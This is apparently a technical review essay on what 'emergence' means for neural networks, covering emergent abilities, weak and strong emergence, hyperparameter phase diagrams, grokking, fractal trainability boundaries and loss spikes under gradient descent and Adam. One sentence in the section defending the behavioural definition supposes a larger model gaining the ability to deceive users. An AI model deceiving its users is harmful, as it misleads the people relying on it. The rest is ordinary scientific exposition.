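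An ability can be absent in small models and still improve gradually as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. No benchmark showed a sharp transition with size. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities", which is a contradiction if "emergent" means sudden. Their result is evidence against a common size at which all models acquire an ability, but it doesn't rule out jumps within a model family, because the pooled curve would still rise gradually if each family jumped at a different size.

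Whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting and what they know. McKenzie distinguishes between whether scientists could deduce a property from the parts and their interactions and whether anyone did predict it. Theorists predicted topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surfaces, but not superconductivity. Both are new states of matter, so it would be odd to call only superconductivity emergent. The notebook entry *Emergent Properties* similarly objects that this criterion makes emergence depend on what people happened to notice first. For language models, one can ask more narrowly whether a particular forecasting method, applied to particular smaller models, gave the right answer about a larger model before anyone trained it.

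Du and colleagues' results for MMLU suggest that an ability can jump with model size and still be predictable from pretraining loss. But loss does not always predict ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a study by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities after a change in the data.

It is also hard to say what a language model was not trained to do. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites studies that call numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning emergent because nobody trained the models specifically for them. But a model that learns to predict text from the web is trained on many sums and legal arguments. To show that an ability is untrained, researchers would have to search the training data for the task or deliberately leave it out. Even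 an untrained ability need not appear suddenly. Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on the RACE reading test, although they were trained only to predict text.

### Anderson's argument

Wei and colleagues trace their definition to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that knowing these laws is enough to reconstruct everything else. Physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. Anderson holds that larger and more complex systems have new properties, and that understanding these properties takes research as fundamental as particle physics.

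The essay's first example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. In a state that does not change with time, the molecule is an equal mixture of both orientations, so it is as symmetric as the laws that govern it. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape, is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. In the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride, nobody had observed measurable flipping. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips in practice, so chemists can treat its left- or right-handedness as permanent.

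This is a qualitative change in how scientists describe molecules, but there is no jump along the way. Anderson says that transitions become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. His essay is also about describing a system with many parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compare the test scores of separate models. The essay doesn't use the word "emergence", and McKenzie notes that Anderson first used the term in print in 1981.

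One can state this sense of emergence more exactly. Let $x_t$ be the complete state of a system at time $t$, and let $X_t=F(x_t)$ be a much shorter list of large-scale variables calculated from it. Physicists call $F$ a coarse-graining. The large-scale description is self-sufficient if

$$P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t,x_t)=P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t).$$

Once the large-scale variables are known, the details do not help predict what those variables will do next. The variables are then said to screen off the details. In practice, this usually holds only approximately.

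Temperature is a simple example. A single gas particle has no temperature, but a large number of particles does, because temperature is proportional to their average kinetic energy. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the relative size of temperature fluctuations as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ particles, which is about 10% for 100 particles, 1% for 10,000, and one part in 100 billion for $10^{22}$. Temperature therefore becomes better defined as particles are added, without any threshold. Rizi compares this with language models that can do arithmetic only once they are large enough, but the comparison is misleading if it suggests that temperature appears at a particular size.

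Something similar can happen inside a network. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 can be described much more briefly by its five frequencies than by a list of its weights. The structure that makes this shorter description possible developed while the test loss was still flat, before the sudden improvement.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers mostly ask whether one can derive the properties of a whole from its parts. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it is not deducible from the low-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the low-level principles. In the Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and patterns called gliders travel across it. Gliders surprise people who know only the rules, but they follow from the rules and the starting grid, so they are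 only weakly emergent. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

Whether a property is unexpected depends on the observer. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, offers a more objective criterion: a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts only by simulating the system step by step, with no formula that gives the answer directly. He argues that strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that its parts cannot explain, plays no role in present-day science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that weak emergence is compatible with the view that physical facts determine everything, while strong emergence is not.

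A network's outputs follow by arithmetic from its weights and input, so no test score is strongly emergent. A score can be weakly emergent, but this has little to do with how suddenly it improves. The network with two weights learns abruptly, yet a short formula gives its output at any time, so its jump is not weakly emergent by Bedau's criterion. No comparable formula gives the abilities of a large language model from its initial weights and training data, so those abilities may well be weakly emergent, including the ones that improve gradually.

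### The case for requiring internal structure

Krakauer and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers should use the word much as physicists do. They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more of the same kind of part leads to a new organization with a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, leads to such an organization.
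- Compression: the system makes use of its own compressed representations.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small set of elements, like an alphabet, that it uses to encode regularities.
- Generalization: abilities from one task also help to solve different tasks.

Every case of emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description that still predicts the system's behaviour. A high score, however suddenly it appeared, does not establish emergence without evidence of such a description inside the network. For example, if a program works only once its last component is in place, its performance jumps when that component is added, even though nothing has emerged.

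They are this strict mainly because they distinguish between two types of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the structure comes largely from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually to fit an enormous amount of text. In the extreme case, the model could have a separate internal counterpart for each regularity in the text and no simpler description. Its impressive behaviour would then come from the data.

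Chalmers drew a similar line in notes from 1990, but he counted neural networks as showing emergence. He defined emergence as complex, interesting function that arises when simple mechanisms combine in simple ways. This excluded COBOL programs, because a programmer supplies their complexity. If Krakauer and colleagues are right, a large language model may be closer to a COBOL program, because its training text supplies the complexity.

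Krakauer and colleagues' best candidate for emergence through compression is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, without comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues still consider this candidate uncertain, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb and they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it. They reject double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as models grow, because simple linear regression shows it too.

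The conditions leave room for judgement. Compression alone can't be enough, because a straight line through 1,000 points compresses them into two numbers. Zichao Wei's *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) has a different requirement: global order must arise from one rule that all positions apply at the same time, using only information from their neighbours. A grid of cells that learned to recognize valid arithmetic expressions meets this requirement. Transformers don't, because attention connects distant positions directly, so no ability of today's language models would count as emergent.

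### The case for the behavioural definition

The plain behavioural definition is much easier to apply because it requires only test results, so it works even for models whose weights are secret. Requiring a known internal mechanism would leave most claims undecided for now. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* favours that requirement but acknowledges that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not been tested against it.

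The behavioural question is also the one that matters for decisions about future models. Wei and colleagues list dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance, and call them prime candidates for later emergence. Anyone planning a larger model needs to know whether it will be able to do such tasks. If a model gains the ability to deceive users, for example, the harm does not depend on whether it has an elegant internal representation.

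Critics can fairly object that whether an ability counts as emergent depends on the test. Zichao Wei considers a concept unreliable if it can appear or disappear with the choice of metric. But this is a reason to name the metric and the cutoff, as one would for any measurement. A more serious weakness is that the definition can only classify abilities after someone has found them. Understanding internal mechanisms might help researchers predict the next emergent ability, so research on mechanisms is valuable even if the definition does not require it. It is clearest to use "emergent ability" only for an ability that was absent and then appears, and to treat suddenness, unpredictability and new internal structure as separate claims that each need evidence.

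### How phase transitions fit in

A phase transition can produce a new level of description. In a magnet below its critical temperature, for example, the magnetization alone summarizes around $10^{23}$ spins. Such a description can also arise without a transition, as temperature does. Conversely, McKenzie points out that a liquid and its vapour differ only in degree, although the density jumps when the liquid boils. By raising the pressure and temperature far enough, one can turn the liquid into a gas without a jump.

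The other senses have even less connection with phase transitions. The linear network with two weight layers has an exact second-order transition as weight decay increases, but its output changes continuously, a formula gives the threshold in advance, the network trains explicitly on its one task, and the model size is fixed. Conversely, when the underlying change is a crossover, exact-match scores can still rise from almost zero to high as models grow, and surprise everyone who looked only at those scores.

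| Sense | Source | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Wei and colleagues | Small models score at chance and large ones clearly above it, on a test with enough questions | Small models of the same family also succeed, given more seeds or longer training |
| Sudden | Wei and colleagues, in their description of the curves | A continuous measure rises steeply across closely spaced sizes in many seeds | The rise spreads out with a continuous measure or more sizes |
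| Unpredictable from smaller models | Wei and colleagues | Good forecasting methods fail when researchers record the forecasts in advance | A forecast recorded in advance succeeds |
| Not explicitly trained for | Studies that Krakauer and colleagues cite | The training data do not contain the task, and the model also solves new variants | The training data contain the task or close equivalents |
| New level of description | Anderson; for networks, Krakauer and colleagues | A few internal variables predict the behaviour, changing them changes it, and the weights add no further information | Prediction requires most of the individual weights, or changing the variables has no effect |
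| Weak emergence | Bedau | Serious attempts to find a short cut fail, and only simulation gives the result | A formula gives the result directly |
| Strong emergence | Chalmers | A fact about the whole does not follow from complete knowledge of the parts | The fact follows from the parts, as a network's outputs follow from its weights and input |

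## Boundaries in hyperparameter phase diagrams

To make a phase diagram of two training settings, a researcher trains a network at each point of a grid, or solves its equations there, and labels the outcome. The meaning of the lines between regions depends on how the outcomes are labelled. A line may mark where behaviour changes in the limit of infinite width, where an equation for the training dynamics has a threshold, or merely where a measurement passes a chosen cutoff.

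### Limits of infinite width

A very wide network can learn in two ways. In lazy training, each weight moves so little that the output is practically a linear function of the weights, and the hidden units respond to inputs much as they did at the start. In feature learning, their responses change substantially. The scales of the initial weights and of the output determine which happens.

Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, a tutorial, derives this for a linear network with three weight layers and about $n$ units in each hidden layer. As $n$ grows, two things stay fixed: the typical initial activity of a hidden unit and the amount by which one training step changes the output. Every layer must also contribute to the improvement. These conditions leave one free choice, the exponent $r$ that sets how fast the change $\Delta h$ in the hidden activity grows with width:

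$$\|\Delta h\|\propto n^{r},\qquad 0\le r\le\tfrac12.$$

One can set $r$ by dividing a lazy network's output by $n^r$ and multiplying its learning rate by $n^{2r}$. The order parameter is the relative change in hidden activity. Total hidden activity $\|h\|$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so the order parameter is proportional to $n^{r-1/2}$. As the width $n$ grows, it shrinks to zero for any $r$ below ½ and stays constant at $r=½$. Karkada therefore describes the transition as discontinuous at infinite width and smooth at any finite width.

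A simpler network shows where the jump comes from. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solved the training of a linear network with one hidden layer of any width $d$, whose output is multiplied by a constant $\gamma$. Their measure of feature learning is the alignment $\zeta$, the cosine of the angle between the hidden units' incoming and outgoing weights. If the input and target are 1, the initial weights are standard normal and both layers have the same learning rate, their solution for a wide network simplifies to a final alignment of

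$$\zeta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\gamma d)^2}}.$$

Setting $\gamma=d^{-s}$ gives these values:

| Width $d$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.75$ | $s=1$ | $s=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

The change around $s=1$ gets sharper as the width grows, but at every width the alignment falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as $\gamma$ increases about twentyfold. Because $s = -\ln\gamma/\ln d$, that factor of 20 covers a smaller interval of $s$ as $d$ grows. In the limit, the alignment does jump as a function of $s$, but the jump comes from the choice of axis. As a function of $\gamma d$, the change from lazy training to feature learning is a crossover.

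A single network doesn't have an exponent, either. A network of width 10,000 with $\gamma=0.001$ satisfies both $\gamma=0.1/\sqrt d$ and $\gamma=10/d$. Widening it by the first rule makes it increasingly lazy, while the second rule keeps its alignment at 0.1. The boundary therefore separates rules for enlarging networks, which is a practical form of Mainwood's worry about the choice of limit.

The influential map in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) sorts initialization rules by the relative change in the input weights as the width goes to infinity. The change tends to zero in the linear regime, stays finite in the critical regime, and grows without bound in the condensed regime, where the weights of active units gather around a few directions. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023)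 extends the map to smooth activation functions. Its axes are exponents for the product and the ratio of the two layers' initial scales, so constant factors don't affect where an initialization falls on the map. Two standard initialization schemes, named after LeCun and He, differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in each layer but occupy the same point. Making the initial output weights ten times larger would not move the point either, although in a network of width 1,000 this has the same effect as changing both exponents by a third.

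These limits still predict trends in finite networks well. Xu and Ziyin trained nonlinear networks on small colour photographs using three lazy scaling rules, under which the relative change in the weights should fall as width to the power −0.5, −1 and −2. The measured exponents were −0.47, −1.08 and −1.93. They also showed that even a network of fixed width becomes lazy if other settings, such as the initial scale, go to infinity in the right proportions.

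### A threshold in the training dynamics

*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) maps a network's training by the ratio of learning rate to batch size and by the variance of its initial weights. The network learned well in one region of the map, was stuck in another, and was prevented from learning by noise in a third. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) derives boundaries for a solvable case.

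In this case, a linear student network with an $N\times D$ weight matrix $W$ learns from a teacher whose matrix $W^*$ contains a single pattern. With unlimited data, a training step of size $\varepsilon$ gives

$$W'=(1-\varepsilon)\,W+\varepsilon\,W^*.$$

Each step rescales the student's initial randomness and adds some of the teacher. The eigenvalues of $WW^{\top}$ show whether the teacher's pattern stands out. Those from the random part fill a continuous band, called the bulk. A weak pattern is lost in it, but a strong enough one produces a separate eigenvalue above the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly in the teacher's direction. This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. If the initial weights have variance $\sigma_W^2/D$ and $r$ now stands for $N/D$, the condition after one step is

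$$\theta^2>\sigma^2\left(\sqrt r+r\right),\qquad \sigma^2=(1-\varepsilon)^2\sigma_W^2,\qquad \theta^2=r\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the remaining randomness and $\theta^2$ measures the strength of the signal. The condition simplifies to $\varepsilon/|1-\varepsilon|>r^{1/4}\sigma_W$. For $r=0.5$ and $\sigma_W=1$, the critical step size is 0.457.

The order parameter is the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and the teacher. As $N$ and $D$ go to infinity in a fixed ratio, this parameter is zero below the threshold, and the formula gives 0.33 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 0.74 at 0.6 and 1 at 1. The transition is continuous because the parameter rises from zero without a jump. Park and colleagues also simulated matrices with $N$ from 128 to 1,024. The curves of the Binder cumulant, which tests whether the transition has a fixed location, crossed at a step size that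 matched the theory. The evidence is stronger than for most claimed transitions in neural networks, because the theory gives the threshold without being fitted to the simulations.

Their phase diagram has $\varepsilon$ on one axis and $1/\sigma_W$ on the other, and contains four regimes. In the ferromagnetic phase, between the critical step size and $\varepsilon=1$, the teacher's pattern stands out and the student approaches it steadily. In the disordered phase, below the critical step size, the bulk hides the pattern. The paramagnetic regime lies above $\varepsilon=1$ and contains a second disordered phase at large initial weights, where overshooting leaves enough randomness to hide the pattern again.

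At the line $\varepsilon=1$, the student reaches the teacher in one step. Park and colleagues call this line an optimization threshold, not a phase transition. As in the earlier example with a single weight, each step multiplies the error by $1-\varepsilon$, so between 1 and 2 the student overshoots on every step but still converges. The error grows only above 2. This matches the general stability limit, a curvature of 2 divided by the learning rate, because the loss here has a curvature of 1. Park and colleagues describe the alignment above $\varepsilon=1$ as fading during training, but by their formula a lasting loss of alignment is possible only above 2.

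The border of the lower disordered phase also moves during training. After $t$ steps, the critical step size is

$$\varepsilon_c(t)=1-\left(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_W\right)^{-1/t}.$$

In the example, the border falls from a step size of 0.457 after one step to 0.024 after 25, and given enough steps the pattern emerges at any step size between 0 and 1. At each fixed time the border is a genuine transition in the large-size limit, but it separates students that have already found the teacher from students that will find it later.

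To test the theory on real data, Park and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs. Its error was low only in a central region of the map. They also compared the leading directions of the first-layer weights across seeds. Many of these directions agreed in the central region, but agreement was no better than chance in the region they identify as disordered. At large step sizes, only the leading direction agreed, and it reflected the main ways the photographs differ rather than features specific to age. The regions therefore differ in what the network learns, as the theory suggests. But the Binder test covers only the linear model, so it is unknown whether these borders sharpen in larger networks or move with longer training.

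### Which type of transition?

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, tried to determine what type of transition a boundary is. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and switched off hidden units at random, at one rate during training and another, $p$, during testing. The test loss was roughly proportional to $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is now the number of training images. The sign of $\alpha$ defines their three phases. More data improves the network in "eumentia", makes it worse in "dementia", and has almost no effect in "amentia".

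When the rate during training was 0.1, the loss curves for $N$ from 10,000 to 60,000 crossed at about $p=0.6$. Pan and colleagues compared two explanations. At an ordinary continuous transition, the loss near the critical rate $p_c$ should depend only on $(p-p_c)N^{1/\nu}$. A Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless (BKT) transition, which occurs in some two-dimensional magnets, sharpens much more slowly as $N$ grows, and the loss should depend only on $(p-p_c)(\ln N)^{1/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is now an exponent. They favour a BKT-like transition, which they say fits better on average.

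The fits hardly support this choice. The reduced chi-squared, which is about 1 for a good fit, was 26.6 for the BKT-like form and 27.4 for the ordinary one. Averaged across the five listed training rates, it was 123.9 for the BKT-like form and 122.7 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary form fits marginally better, but neither fits well. The data could not have separated the two forms, because with the exponents fitted at a training rate of 0.1, both stretch the horizontal axis by 25% when the number of images goes from 10,000 to 60,000.

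A simpler explanation may be that $\alpha$ passes smoothly through zero at $p_c$ while the constant in front of $N^\alpha$ barely changes. The loss would then be roughly proportional to $e^{c(p-p_c)\ln N}$ near $p_c$ for some constant $c$, which is the BKT-like form with $\sigma=1$. The fitted values of $\sigma$ were between 0.8 and 1.1, whereas a standard BKT transition has 0.5. In the limit of infinite data, such a loss would go to zero on one side of $p_c$ and to infinity on the other. As with lazy training, the jump would come from raising a growing number to a smoothly varying power, without the diverging length scale that physicists associate with a critical point. Accuracy fell too gradually for Pan and colleagues to locate a critical point from it.

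### Lines drawn by a cutoff

The borders in the best-known phase diagrams of grokking come from measurements of training runs, not from an equation. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to add the numbers 0 to 9. The model gives each number a trainable position on a line and passes the sum of two positions to a decoder. They varied learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, and recorded how many steps each run needed to reach 90% accuracy on the training sums and on held-out sums. This gave four regions: comprehension (success on both without a long delay), grokking (late success on the held-out sums), memorization (success on the training sums only) and confusion (success on neither).

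There were only ten held-out sums, so a run that ends with nine of them right passes the 90% cutoff but would count as memorization under a 95% cutoff. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses 95%, and it separates comprehension from grokking by whether held-out accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. A run with 45% held-out accuracy at that point counts as grokking, but it would count as comprehension if the 50% cutoff were lowered to 40%.

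The network that learned addition modulo 17 took about 50% longer to reach 90% test accuracy than to reach 50%. If the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the learning rate, as it is along part of Pracher and colleagues' border, raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% would move the border between memorization and grokking to learning rates about 50% higher.

An easy way to check whether a boundary marks an abrupt change is to redraw the map with several cutoffs. If the results fall into two clusters, every cutoff between them gives the same line. If the line moves steadily with the cutoff, it is like a contour on a map of a hillside, and the results do not change abruptly there.

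To count as phases, the regions should also persist as the system grows. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* includes maps for computing $x^y$ modulo $m$, with $m$ from 97 to 1,997. As $m$ increased, the memorization region disappeared and comprehension became more common, while grokking occurred mainly at intermediate values. On this task, grokking does not appear to be a phase that persists in the large-size limit.

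Liu and colleagues also derived a threshold that does not depend on an accuracy cutoff. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right. They calculated the probability that the training sums force all the numbers into an evenly spaced line, and this probability rose steeply when the training set contained about 40% of all sums. The calculation used ten numbers, so it does not show whether the rise becomes sharper with more numbers.

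### A fractal edge

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) examines the boundary between converging and diverging training runs in a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. The initial weights and the data stayed fixed while the learning rates of the two layers varied over a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. Each run usually lasted 500 steps. Doubling the magnification about 50 times kept revealing new detail, over more than ten orders of magnitude. New detail appeared in all six versions of the experiment, including a linear network with two weight layers and a network with a single training example.

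*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on transformers, counted a run as converged if the average of its last 20 losses was below its starting loss. This is also a cutoff, but probably a fairly harmless one, because the loss of a diverging run soon becomes very large.

The estimated fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. The dimension $D$ determines how much knowing the settings more precisely helps to predict the outcome. If we know the settings to within a distance $\delta$, the area of the map where the outcome is uncertain is proportional to $\delta^{2-D}$. Halving $\delta$ halves that area for a smooth curve, but shrinks it by only about 1.4% for $D=1.98$.

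Near a fractal edge, runs may diverge, converge again and diverge again many times as the learning rate rises, so there is no single critical rate. The map still has one region where runs converge and another where they diverge, but a band of mixed outcomes separates them. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the edge is not fractal where the first layer's learning rate is close to zero. Only the output layer trains there, which amounts to linear regression. The edge isn't fractal in Park and colleagues' linear model either, where it is the line $\varepsilon=2$.

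This structure can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss produces it, once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex. The paper also reports that a fractal confined to a very narrow range is easy to miss without very fine sampling. A smooth-looking border on an ordinary phase diagram, such as one with 84 by 90 points, is therefore weak evidence that the border is smooth.

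The edge is fractal only in the limit of infinitely many steps. With a smooth activation function, the outcome of a finite run varies smoothly with the hyperparameters, so the edge after 500 steps should consist of ordinary curves at a fine enough scale. Sohl-Dickstein's images reached the limits of the computer's arithmetic before that scale became visible.

The result also comes from a single small network with fixed initial weights. Other initial weights would probably give a different pattern, and averaging over many seeds might replace the intricate edge with a gradual rise in the chance of divergence. A sharp phase boundary could still exist in the limit of large networks if the range of hyperparameters where some seeds converge and others diverge narrowed as networks grew, but Sohl-Dickstein kept the width at 16 and so did not test this.

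## How optimization instability produces loss spikes

The mechanism behind many loss spikes already appears with the simplest training rule and a loss shaped like a parabola. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\frac12hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta h\,x_t=(1-\eta h)\,x_t.$$

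In the earlier example with a single weight, the curvature was 1 and the learning rate had to stay below 2. In general, the error shrinks while $\eta h$ is below 2. Above that, each step lands farther from the minimum, on the opposite side, so the run is unstable when $h>2/\eta$. If the curvature is 5% above this limit, the loss grows by 21% per step, or tenfold in about 12 steps. If it is 50% above, the loss quadruples at every step.

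The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature along every direction in parameter space, and its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. Training becomes unstable if the curvature along even one direction exceeds the limit, but the loss may not rise immediately. Suppose that $\eta=1$, and that a steep direction and a flat direction have curvatures of 2.1 and 0.1 and initial errors of 0.01 and 1. The loss falls from 0.050 to 0.004 over the first 16 steps, because progress in the flat direction outweighs the growing error in the steep one. It then rises, reaching 1.4 by step 50.

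### A spike with two weights

An unstable run never recovers on a parabola, but in a network the curvature depends on the weights, so the run may move to a place where it is stable again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) illustrates this with the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Its minima form a valley along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, and the curvature across the valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

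Farid used a learning rate of 0.95, for which the limit is $2/0.95\approx2.11$, and started near $w_1=1.6$, $w_2=0.4$, where the curvature is above it. The loss rose tenfold in two steps, and the run then settled where the curvature was 2.01. Starting from exactly those two values gives nearly the same path:

| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_1w_2$ | Loss | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
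| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| End | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.01 |

The curvature at a minimum is $2+(w_1-w_2)^2$, so the minima are flattest where the weights are equal. Each step multiplies the difference $w_1-w_2$ by $1+\eta(w_1w_2-1)$. At the top of the spike this factor is −0.08, so the next step shrinks the difference from 1.27 to 0.10 in size. The large error therefore moves the run to a flatter part of the valley. With a learning rate above 1, the stability limit would be below 2, the lowest curvature of any minimum, so no minimum would be stable.

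### The catapult effect and the edge of stability

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult effect and analysed it in a linear network with one hidden layer of width $n$. For a single example with target 0, the output $f$ and the curvature $\lambda$ follow

$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big)f_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

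In a wide network, the curvature barely changes if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the initial curvature. Between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, called the catapult range, the loss grows until the squared network output $f^2$ is comparable to the width $n$. The curvature then drops below $2/\eta$, and training converges. Above $4/\lambda_0$, training diverges. In networks with ReLU units, the upper limit was closer to $12/\lambda_0$. An image network reached its best test accuracy in the catapult range.

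*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes the boundary at $2/\lambda_0$ as reminiscent of a phase transition, because it becomes sharper as the width $n$ grows. The order parameter would be the ratio of the final curvature to the initial curvature. For a very wide network, the equations imply that this ratio is 1 below the boundary and falls by about 2% for each 1% that the learning rate is above it, so the ratio has a kink at the boundary, as at a continuous transition. The infinite-width limit requires training time to grow like $\log n$, because the spike takes that long to develop.

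But the width $n$ matters only through the starting value, because it disappears from both equations if we measure the output in units of $\sqrt n$. A network with two weights and a tiny initial output would have an equally sharp kink. The sharpening therefore comes from a small starting value, as in abrupt learning with two weights, and not from many units changing together.

Networks can also reach the limit from below. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that, under gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$. It then stays close to that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This is the edge of stability. Farid explains it with a model by Alex Damian and colleagues. The error $x$ in the steepest direction is still multiplied by $1-\eta h$ at each step, but the sharpness $h$ now changes as well:

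$$h_{t+1}-h_t=\eta\,(a-c\,x_t^2).$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which training increases the sharpness, and $c$ is a positive constant. When the sharpness is above the limit, the oscillation in $x$ grows until $x^2$ is large enough to bring the sharpness back down.

Farid also trained a small transformer with 56 learning rates and three seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final sharpness was typically 7% above the limit. In the 26 runs that Farid examined more closely, the curvature averaged along the actual steps matched the limit to within 0.2%. A sharpness slightly above $2/\eta$ is therefore normal in such runs and usually causes only small oscillations; the loss spikes only if something delays the correction.

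### How Adam changes the threshold

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The first average smooths the gradient $g$. The second, called the second-moment estimate, measures the gradient's recent size. Dividing the first average by the square root of the second gives each weight its own effective learning rate of about $\eta/\sqrt v$. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

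This division can make training unstable even on the parabola $\frac12\theta^2$. The gradients shrink as the weight approaches the minimum, so $v$ shrinks and the effective learning rate keeps growing. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that the loss spiked whenever the effective learning rate reached about 38, whatever the value of $\eta$.

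The limit is 38 instead of 2 because of the first average. At the threshold, the gradient changes sign at every step and mostly cancels out in the average, leaving only $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of its size. With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$, that is 1/19. For a network with Hessian $H_t$, Bai and colleagues combine both effects in the preconditioned Hessian:

$$\hat H_t=\frac{1}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}\right)H_t.$$

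Training becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of $\hat H_t$ exceeds $2/\eta$. This condition treats $v$ as constant over a few steps, which is reasonable when $\beta_2$ is close to 1.

### Five stages of a spike

Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers. The second-moment estimate decays, so the preconditioned curvature rises.
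3. The preconditioned curvature passes $2/\eta$ and the gradients start to grow. They are still smaller than $\sqrt v$, so $v$ keeps decaying by a factor of about $\beta_2$ per step. The curvature moves further above the limit, and the loss spikes.
4. The gradients become larger than $\sqrt v$. The estimate rises and the preconditioned curvature falls.
5. The curvature drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

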